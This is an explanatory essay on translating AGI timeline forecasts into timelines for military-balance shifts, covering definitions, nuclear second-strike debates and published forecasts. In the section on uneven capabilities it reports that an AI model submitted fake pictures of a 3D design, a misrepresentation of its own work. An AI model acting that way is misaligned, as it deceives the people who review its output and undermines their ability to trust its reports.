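# Translating AGI timeline forecasts into timelines for military-balance shifts

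## Why the date of AGI is not the date of a military shift

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as skilled people. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies have published estimates of when it will arrive. People who study war read these estimates closely because a state with AGI might gain a large military advantage over a state without it. But the estimates don't cover when the state that owns the system could use it to defeat or coerce a rival, which may be months or decades after AGI arrives, or never.

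Confusing the two dates can do harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that expects its rival to build AGI in 2028, and assumes it will be defeated that year, has a reason to cut corners on safety or even to attack first. If it thought the military consequences would take until 2040, it would have twelve more years to build defences, negotiate, or discover that its fear was exaggerated.

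### The terms

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour, while other definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Under a cognitive definition, a system that could do the work of a competent accountant, a software engineer, an intelligence analyst and most other desk workers would count as AGI even if it couldn't change a tyre. The difference is large for a military forecast, because people or other machines would still have to do physical work such as repairing trucks.

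Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, which must be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. AI that ran laboratories and factories and made an economy grow several times faster than any has before would be transformative even if it wrote poor legal briefs. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares its possible lead over people to the lead people have over frogs or fieldmice. A system would be superintelligent if, in field after field, it solved in an afternoon an engineering problem on which the best human teams had spent their careers.

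The military balance is the relative strength of rival states' armed forces, meaning what each could do to the other in a war. If one navy doubles its submarines while the other doubles its ability to find them, the balance may barely change. Most writers on AGI have in mind a shift that gives one state a decisive military advantage, which is enough superiority to defeat or coerce a rival great power, despite its nuclear forces, without suffering unacceptable losses. Writers on AI often use "decisive strategic advantage" for much the same idea, as in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

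An arrival date is the date on which AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasters usually give probabilities for a range of dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at essentially all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts since then have been earlier. The military lag is the time from the milestone to a stated military outcome. If an AI that flies a fighter aircraft better than any human pilot appears in 2028, and the first squadrons able to fight with it are ready in 2035, the military lag is seven years.

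### Adding the lag

The basic sum is short:

date of the military outcome = arrival date of the milestone + military lag

With invented figures it looks like this.

| AGI arrives | Military lag | Military outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 2030 |
| 2028 | 12 years | 2040 |
| 2036 | 2 years | 2038 |

The forecasters in the first two rows give the same date for AGI, but their dates for the military shift are a decade apart. The forecaster in the last row expects AGI eight years later than the one in the middle row, yet expects the military balance to shift two years sooner. Most of the public argument over AGI timelines can therefore settle only when AGI will arrive, not when the military balance will shift.

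Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three targets that forecasts tend to conflate: technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. They note that respondents to one survey forecast machines better than humans at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour, which in their reading also requires economic deployment, only by 2116. The 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of the lag between capability and deployment, because the two questions differ in other ways too, and Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can move answers to the same question by ten to fifteen years. Still, the respondents plainly did not expect every consequence to follow as soon as the capability arrives.

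### The Gulf War argument and the problem of conversion

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a quick military shift in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, dug into prepared positions, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies that were not exotic: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

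Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could put a state 20 or 30 years ahead of a serious rival by supplying billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The twentieth century's shift from horses and trenches to tank armies would take a couple of years, and the shift to nuclear missiles a couple more. At that pace, a state only a few years ahead of its rival would have technology decades more advanced.

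A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, so a lead of two or three years would match the 20- or 30-year technological lead of the Gulf War. A one-year lead would give only ten years, and progress would have to be twice as fast to give 20. Aschenbrenner said "less than a decade", so his claim is consistent, but its low end, a one-year lead, requires a faster explosion of research than its high end.

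A larger difficulty with the comparison is that the coalition's lead in 1991 was in equipment that trained crews already had, while a lead on superintelligence begins as a lead in software and ideas. Aschenbrenner described two ways to turn that into a military lead. In the first, AI solves robotics, and robot factories multiply and produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. The second skips most of the manufacturing. If AI doing AI research set off a rapid intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces before the leader had deployed its AI widely. On this view, the lag depends heavily on the kind of weapon. But even Aschenbrenner, the leading advocate of a fast shift, allowed for some lag. He conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could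 slow things down", and claimed only that older militaries would be outclassed "within a matter of years".

Negele and colleagues report that critics also dispute the history, attributing the Iraqi collapse partly to Iraq's isolation and its forces' poor training, command and morale. If the critics are right, the same technological gap would give less of an advantage against a competent great power.

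This 2024 argument was an untested projection based on an expectation of AGI around 2027. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) still cites it as a leading statement of the view that small leads could be decisive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the milder claim that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations.

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues the opposite. It takes no position on when AGI will come, but assumes that AGI exists or soon will and examines what the United States or China would gain. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state that has AGI must still apply it, and the AI must be able to carry out specific, valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with other ways of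 doing them. If an AGI could pick a submarine out of ocean noise, but the sensors and computing it needed cost more than a fleet of patrol aircraft that found just as many submarines, the navy would gain very little. CNAS adds that conversion could sometimes prove unworkable, so some military shifts may never follow AGI.

People close to military organisations also tend to emphasise adoption. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the institution assimilates it, and compared a force that can't do so to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, concluded in 2026 that a lead of a few months in AI models means almost nothing militarily because armed forces need years to absorb them, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner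 concluded.

The two camps differ partly because Aschenbrenner counts from superintelligence and CNAS counts from AGI. Anyone who attaches military dominance to the AGI date in *Situational Awareness* leaves out the time between AGI and superintelligence. The camps also disagree substantively about how long it takes to convert AI capability into military advantage, and whether that conversion can fail. The historical evidence favours the slower view. Negele and colleagues observe that most innovations bring no sudden jump in military advantage, and that the arguable exceptions, such as the tank, stealth and early reconnaissance satellites, are rare. But there is no historical case in which machines did the research, so the record is a reasonable starting point that can't settle the question alone.

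### Why the sum is harder than it looks

The date of AGI and the lag between AGI and a military shift are both uncertain, and the lag has been studied less. Even the lag's starting point may be unclear. CNAS raises the possibility that the emergence of AGI will be neither discrete nor observable, in which case two governments could disagree about whether it has happened.

AI may also shorten the lag that the forecaster is trying to estimate. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, putting it fifty years past the level expected at the end of the service life of the American Columbia-class submarines, which rely on being hard to find. The last of the twelve boats would not yet have made its first deployment. But only the research speeds up in this example, and a navy would still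 have to build the sensors and get them to sea. If four years of the twelve-year lag in the table are research, doing that research ten times faster cuts the lag to 8.4 years. The lag would fall to 1.2 years only if every stage sped up tenfold.

One of the main disputes is over how much of the remainder would shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt that AI will speed up their manufacture enough in the short term. Aschenbrenner assumed that robotics would be solved. Other delays come from people and institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take the prospect of rapid change seriously, but they think new institutions and treaties can take years to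 negotiate and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. An agreement to base new weapons on an ally's territory seems likely to face similar delays.

Some of the preparation can start before AGI arrives. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that military AI programmes stall because they lack clean data, secure places to run the software, clear authority to use it and connections to older systems. An armed force can fix all of these with the AI it has now. If these preparations make up four years of the twelve-year lag and the force begins in 2026, it will have completed two years of them by the time AGI arrives in 2028, and the outcome moves from 2040 to 2038. Some of the shift may even come before AGI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that many of the benefits of AI's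 speed in war would be available well before AI reaches that level, so the lag could be negative for an outcome that depends only on speed.

Finally, even if the leader fields everything on schedule, the balance may hardly change, because rivals can respond. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each advance in drones has led to jamming and netting, and where anything that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's first target. An army with AGI would have to replace its machines constantly, and would gain less against an advanced opponent without AGI than one would expect from the technology alone. The rival may also steal the technology or build its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state about to fall behind would at least consider sabotage or missile strikes.

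Turning an AGI forecast into a military one therefore takes several steps. The forecaster first has to choose the military outcome and define what would count as reaching it, including whether the advantage must hold against nuclear forces. The next step is to pick an AI milestone whose published forecasts use a matching definition. The forecaster then breaks the lag between the milestone and the outcome into stages and estimates it from how long armed forces have taken to adopt software and to field new weapons in large numbers, and from how much time AI could cut from research, testing, approval and production. The result needs adjusting for how fast AI improves after the milestone, how much computing power is available to run it, and how far behind the rival is. It makes sense to combine the dates and the lags into a single set of probabilities only after these steps.

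## Define the military outcome to be dated

A shift in the military balance could mean that one air force has flown a new kind of drone in combat, or that one state could destroy another's nuclear weapons and survive. These events may be decades apart, and the harder one may never happen.

Most writers on AGI have one of four outcomes in mind. The table gives a test for each, from easiest to hardest. The thresholds are examples, but without one, almost any later event could count as success.

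| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| First operational use | A military unit uses the AI in a real operation, not a trial or an exercise |
| Measurable edge in one kind of operation | On a measure chosen beforehand, such as aircraft lost per target destroyed, the state does at least twice as well as its rival for a year |
| Conventional superiority in one theatre | In most independent war games, the state takes or holds a named territory against the rival's non-nuclear forces |
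| Ability to neutralise nuclear retaliation | The state could attack with 99% confidence that no more than a stated number of nuclear weapons would reach it |

First use is the easiest military outcome to reach, and armed forces reached it years ago with earlier AI. CNAS (2023) described an AI-piloted quadcopter from Shield AI that had already flown in real operations. A forecast of first use therefore has to specify which AI it covers. For a system that meets a stated definition of AGI, first use might come within weeks of the milestone, since a headquarters can query a new model on the day it gets access.

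An edge in one kind of operation can matter a great deal. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. The test in the table runs for a year so that the opponent has time to adapt.

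Superiority in a theatre is harder to observe without a war. One of Fearon's examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by using AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces in the region. War games could indicate whether this would work, but the results would depend on what their designers assumed about each side's AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance.

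The test for neutralising retaliation is the hardest to apply, because no state can rehearse the attack and its planners would keep their estimates secret. Outsiders would have to look for indirect signs, such as a navy tracking all of its rival's missile submarines for months. If the rival suddenly put its missiles on higher alert, that would show only what its government believed.

### The conditions for a decisive military advantage

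In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They take the assumption that it would from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and work out what else those people would have to accept, without arguing for the assumption themselves.

One condition is a sudden leap in military capability. Advantage is relative, so if better AI improved weapons only gradually, a rival with its own programme could keep roughly level. It would also have time to notice the leader's progress and halt the project by threats or force. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress could be decisive if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely. They are less sure that AGI or transformative AI would be enough. The benefits of AGI might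 go to the state that spread it best through its economy, regardless of who built it first. If transformative AI spread as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, rivals could probably keep up.

The more demanding condition is that superintelligence undermines a nuclear power's credible threat to retaliate. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but Katzke and Futerman observe that it isn't willing to risk losing a major city to do so. Better American tanks and drones don't remove that risk as long as China can still destroy the city.

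### What it would take to prevent a second strike

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. The United States can retaliate with bombers and with missiles kept in submarines and hardened silos. Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global risks, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to defeat such forces. An attacker could destroy them all before they fire, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or intercept the missiles in flight.

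Submarines are the hardest to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would probably have to combine sonar, underwater drones, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite searches for faint surface wakes. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

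Missile trucks move in short bursts between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting, often at night or under cloud. AI could narrow the search by sorting satellite images and intercepted signals faster than human analysts. A smaller search area would help the attacker a great deal, because in most unclassified models it has a limited number of nuclear warheads and uses them to bombard the whole area where a truck might be.

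Success rates that would be excellent in most other operations are too low here. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 trucks, and each result were independent of the others, it would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. If it also had to destroy ten submarines, with an independent 95% chance against each, its chance of destroying every truck and submarine would be 22%.

Disabling the command network might delay retaliation without preventing it. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack might mainly give the attacker time to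 carry out the rest of the strike.

Interceptors would have to stop whatever survived. They would have less than 30 minutes to tell warheads from much cheaper decoys and stop missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a defence that stopped 90% of warheads would let through 20 from a submarine that fired 200.

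*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory would have to be before a first strike was worth trying:

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Here p is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If we ignore I, a 22% chance of success would require a prize worth more than three and a half times the damage. At 90%, the prize would need to be worth only a ninth of the damage. The formula assumes that leaders care only about the average result, but most would presumably want much better odds than it requires before risking their cities.

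### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that AI could undermine deterrence, mostly by making weapons cheaper. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale. In Pimpale's view, AI that did most of the intellectual work in aerospace could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

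A state with a large AI lead could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar and laser satellites would search for submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and the same radar satellites would find missile trucks. Missiles on low trajectories could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, leaving the other side little time to launch on warning. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles launched by any forces that survived. Pimpale also expects accurate, low-yield warheads to cut deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

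The defender could build more missiles, but only at the old prices. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the side building missiles would go broke instead.

But that illustration needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and even that is a lot to expect from automating desk work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and overheads make up between half and about two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from components and production. Some of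 it might, since a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The attacker also might not need the full saving, because the interceptors would have to stop only the missiles that the first strike had missed.

### The case that it could not

Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, against an opponent trying to make them fail, and nobody could test the whole attack in advance. He doesn't see how an AI could estimate the chance of success with any confidence.

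The defender also has many ways to respond, and most don't require AGI. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities and leave them there. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

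Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer. This is the weakest part of the case, because a problem can be too hard to solve perfectly and still allow very good approximations. Winter-Levy, who agrees with most of Fearon's conclusions, wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

A better objection is that countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, isn't expected to be finished until 2031. If AI sped up science significantly, a navy that takes this long to change its forces might never catch up. It also isn't clear that good modifications exist. But some countermeasures are much quicker than building a new submarine. An army can hang netting over roads, and a navy can play recordings of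 a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast AI progress could open a dangerous window before the rival adapted. The rival might not notice if the leader's AI got better at analysing images and signals it already collected. The US Navy set a partial precedent between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale's plan would be much easier to notice, since a rival could watch the satellites and interceptors going up. Pimpale expects that the rival might respond by expanding its arsenal or sabotaging the leader's AI.

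People also disagree about how much of an arsenal a strike would have to destroy to succeed. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, an attack that destroys 90% of the rival's weapons has still failed, because the other 10% would devastate the attacker. But the US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. A forecaster has to specify how many cities the attacker could lose before the strike counts as a failure, and the date could move by many years depending on whether that limit is zero or ten.

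The case against a disarming strike is stronger. Pimpale shows that lower costs could remove obstacles that many people treat as permanent, but the strike would still need several unproven sensors to work together against an opponent who had years to prepare. A very fast takeoff would weaken this conclusion, so a forecaster should give the outcome a low probability rather than rule it out.

### Wonder weapons and RAND's four competitions

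In a list of security problems that AGI could pose, which Fearon quotes, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND separate the "sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons" from a broader shift in the balance of global power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects candidates for such weapons, from drone swarms and bioweapons to cyber attacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. These weapons would not all produce the same military outcome. A drone swarm might win a war over an island while every enemy missile submarine remained safe at sea.

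Fearon considers sudden wonder weapons too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race. RAND's later work also describes a less sudden change. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI might affect four contests that recur in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

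ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper drones, in which each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, scores each side by multiplying the quality of each unit by the square of the number of units. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, so drones that arrived a few at a time would do worse.

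ScienceBlog reports an estimate that one crewed Chinese J-20 would cost as much as 4.7 robotic fighters roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental drone. At that rate, 950 of the robots would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. This difference in cost is relevant to both an edge in air combat and superiority in a theatre, and it means that the state with the better AI could lose to a state with adequate AI and more aircraft.

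The contest between hiding and finding affects both theatre superiority and nuclear retaliation, and the RAND team expects AI to help the side that hides. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time movements for gaps in satellite coverage. Geist makes the same argument about nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts it with the worry of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that superintelligence could open opportunities for a disarming strike. A failed forecast from the 1990s supports Geist. As War on the Rocks recalled in 2019, an American military leader promised that anything moving on the surface of the earth could be found and targeted in the first quarter of the 21st century, but missile trucks can still hide now that the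 period has ended.

The RAND researchers expect less change in command. Most armed forces that use "mission command" let senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. A brilliant AI at headquarters wouldn't make this obsolete, because units at the front would still know things that headquarters didn't. AI could make both levels better at their jobs. That might give an army an advantage in particular operations, but we could infer little from it about nuclear retaliation.

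Cyber attackers have the advantage today, since they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code. AI could reduce that advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws, which would protect both ordinary forces and nuclear command networks. But the AI that guards a network would also be a target, and an enemy who took it over might control everything on it. Armed forces would also have to replace their old software before they got the full benefit, so attackers may gain first.

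AI could help defenders on land as well. Fearon guesses that once both sides had AGI, better surveillance and targeting would favour the defence, because attackers have to cross open ground. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to take. If they are right, two armies could both improve enormously without either becoming able to conquer the other.

### Why superior weapons may not deliver political results

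A state that passed every test in the table might still fail to get what it wanted. Weisiger notes that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. Propaganda written by AGI wouldn't necessarily have helped, because no message, however well written, reliably persuades people to act against their core interests. People under occupation might even resist more fiercely if they suspected that an AI had written the messages they heard.

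Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can demand. Fearon compares a conflict without them to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet American superiority hasn't made it give up its nuclear weapons. Even a nuclear monopoly may be hard to use. The United States had one for several years after 1945 but didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an attack.

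The political effects can also come before the military capability. Karl Mueller, writing in the same essay collection as Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI may matter more for stability than what it can do. A forecaster who wants to date the danger of war should therefore estimate when leaders will start to fear a disarming strike, which could be years before one is possible.

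### Forecasting the easy outcome and reporting the hard one

The usual mistake is to estimate when armed forces will start using advanced AI, or gain an edge from it, and report that as the date of military dominance. Some theoretical work does not distinguish between these outcomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a state that attains AGI and keeps it aligned will dominate its rival completely in every domain. In that model, the date of AGI is the date of dominance because the equations don't allow for a second strike. By contrast, a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race would not "rule the world".

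The Gulf War comparison can mislead in the same way. In 1991 the coalition had conventional superiority in one theatre against a state without nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", but the Gulf War is no evidence for the nuclear part of that claim.

Suppose a forecaster gives these invented probabilities for 2035.

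| Outcome by 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|
| First operational use of AGI | 95% |
| Measurable edge in one kind of operation | 70% |
| Conventional superiority in one theatre | 30% |
| Ability to neutralise nuclear retaliation | 3% |

A newspaper could take the second row and report a 70% chance that AGI will shift the military balance by 2035. A reader who took this to mean that one great power would be able to disarm another would overstate the forecaster's estimate for that outcome more than twentyfold.

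## Choose the AI milestone and its arrival forecast

After defining the military outcome, a forecaster needs to choose an AI milestone to count from. Forecasters usually choose AGI, largely because so many people publish dates for it. But breaking into a military network and running a drone factory require different abilities, and AI could master one years before the other.

### Five milestones and the routes they open

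Most routes that writers on AI and war describe start from one of five milestones. The tests in the table are examples, and a forecaster could make any of them stricter.

| Milestone | Example of a test | Military route |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber capability | Working alone, the AI breaks into well-defended networks as often as a top professional team | Cyber attack and defence |
| Automated AI research | An AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones | None directly, but it brings the other milestones closer |
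| AI that can do any remote job | The AI matches skilled professionals at nearly all desk work | Intelligence analysis, planning, military software, weapon design |
| AI that can run robots for most physical work | Thousands of robots build and repair equipment as cheaply as human crews | Mass production of drones, missiles and interceptors |
| Superintelligence | The AI far outperforms the best human teams in nearly every field | New kinds of weapon, perhaps including the means for a disarming strike |

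Expert-level cyber capability leads most directly to a military outcome, because the weapon and most of its targets are software. It could give a state an edge in cyber operations, but it couldn't occupy territory or, in Winter-Levy's view, disarm a nuclear power by itself.

A company that automated AI research would build better AI sooner, but its country's armed forces would be no stronger until some later system hacked, planned, designed or flew something for them. Automated AI research is therefore not a military milestone, though it is easily mistaken for one. Some of the most alarming forecasts of late 2026 are about it.

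AI that can do any remote job fits the cognitive definitions of AGI. It could sort intercepted messages, plan supply routes and design a missile, but people would still have to build the missile and test-fire it.

A robotics milestone should require many working robots, because one robot assembling a drone in a demonstration wouldn't change the military balance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. But if the milestone already includes thousands of working robots, the forecaster shouldn't also count the time needed to build them as part of the military lag.

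Superintelligence is the milestone behind most claims of a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner started his timeline from it, and Katzke and Futerman doubted that anything less would be enough. Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike starts from an earlier milestone, AI that does most of the intellectual work in aerospace. Forecasters who expect the same outcome by different routes can therefore need different milestones.

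### Why "AGI" alone is a poor starting point

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score this a year later. Benaich does score his predictions, and he marked the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But a military forecaster can't use "AGI 2027", because without a definition there is no way to tell whether the AI could design or build a torpedo.

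Similar milestones can get very different forecasts even when they are carefully defined. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

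An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so deployment shouldn't explain the gap between the survey's dates for tasks and occupations, although Sarma and colleagues read it that way. The dates are now out of date, but the gap is a good reason to check the exact question behind any newer forecast.

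Definitions could also affect what a government does in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Participants met under a simulated national security adviser to recommend a course of action to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a threshold that it claimed was AGI.

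Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Predd and colleagues add that some options for helping American AI could have made the crisis with China less stable. We can't infer from six role-played meetings how long a real government would have to act. But two advisers who agree that AGI is a year away may recommend very different policies without noticing why, if one means a system that can do office work and the other means something close to superintelligence.

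### Capabilities arrive unevenly

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. AI had also found new weaknesses in cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced in December that they had restricted access to the findings. But Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, completed only 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the release.

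The index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Some of the early gain came from adding a second AI that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

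AI systems can fail in strange ways. On a 3D modelling job, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its design, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the file and examining the shape. An air force that used such a system to design aircraft parts would have to check every drawing.

Performance is uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

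A military route opens when AI can do the hardest step on that route, even if it can't do much else. If an AI found a practical way to break a cipher that a rival's army relied on, the AI's owner could read that army's orders, even if the same AI couldn't edit a video to a client's satisfaction. Some military routes may therefore open before AGI arrives by any definition, and a forecaster who starts counting only when AGI arrives would miss them. There is no public evidence that the cryptographic findings of 2026 have opened such a route, and the two companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

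### Arrival forecasts in late 2026

Published forecast dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is at the early end. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed that forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and thought it slightly too early. OpenAI published its own target in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Croxton reported experts' views for the military news site Defense One in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

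The latest arrival dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the answers of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, falls in between.

| Forecaster and date | What arrives | Forecast |
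|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
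| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Croxton, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Possible as soon as 2027 |
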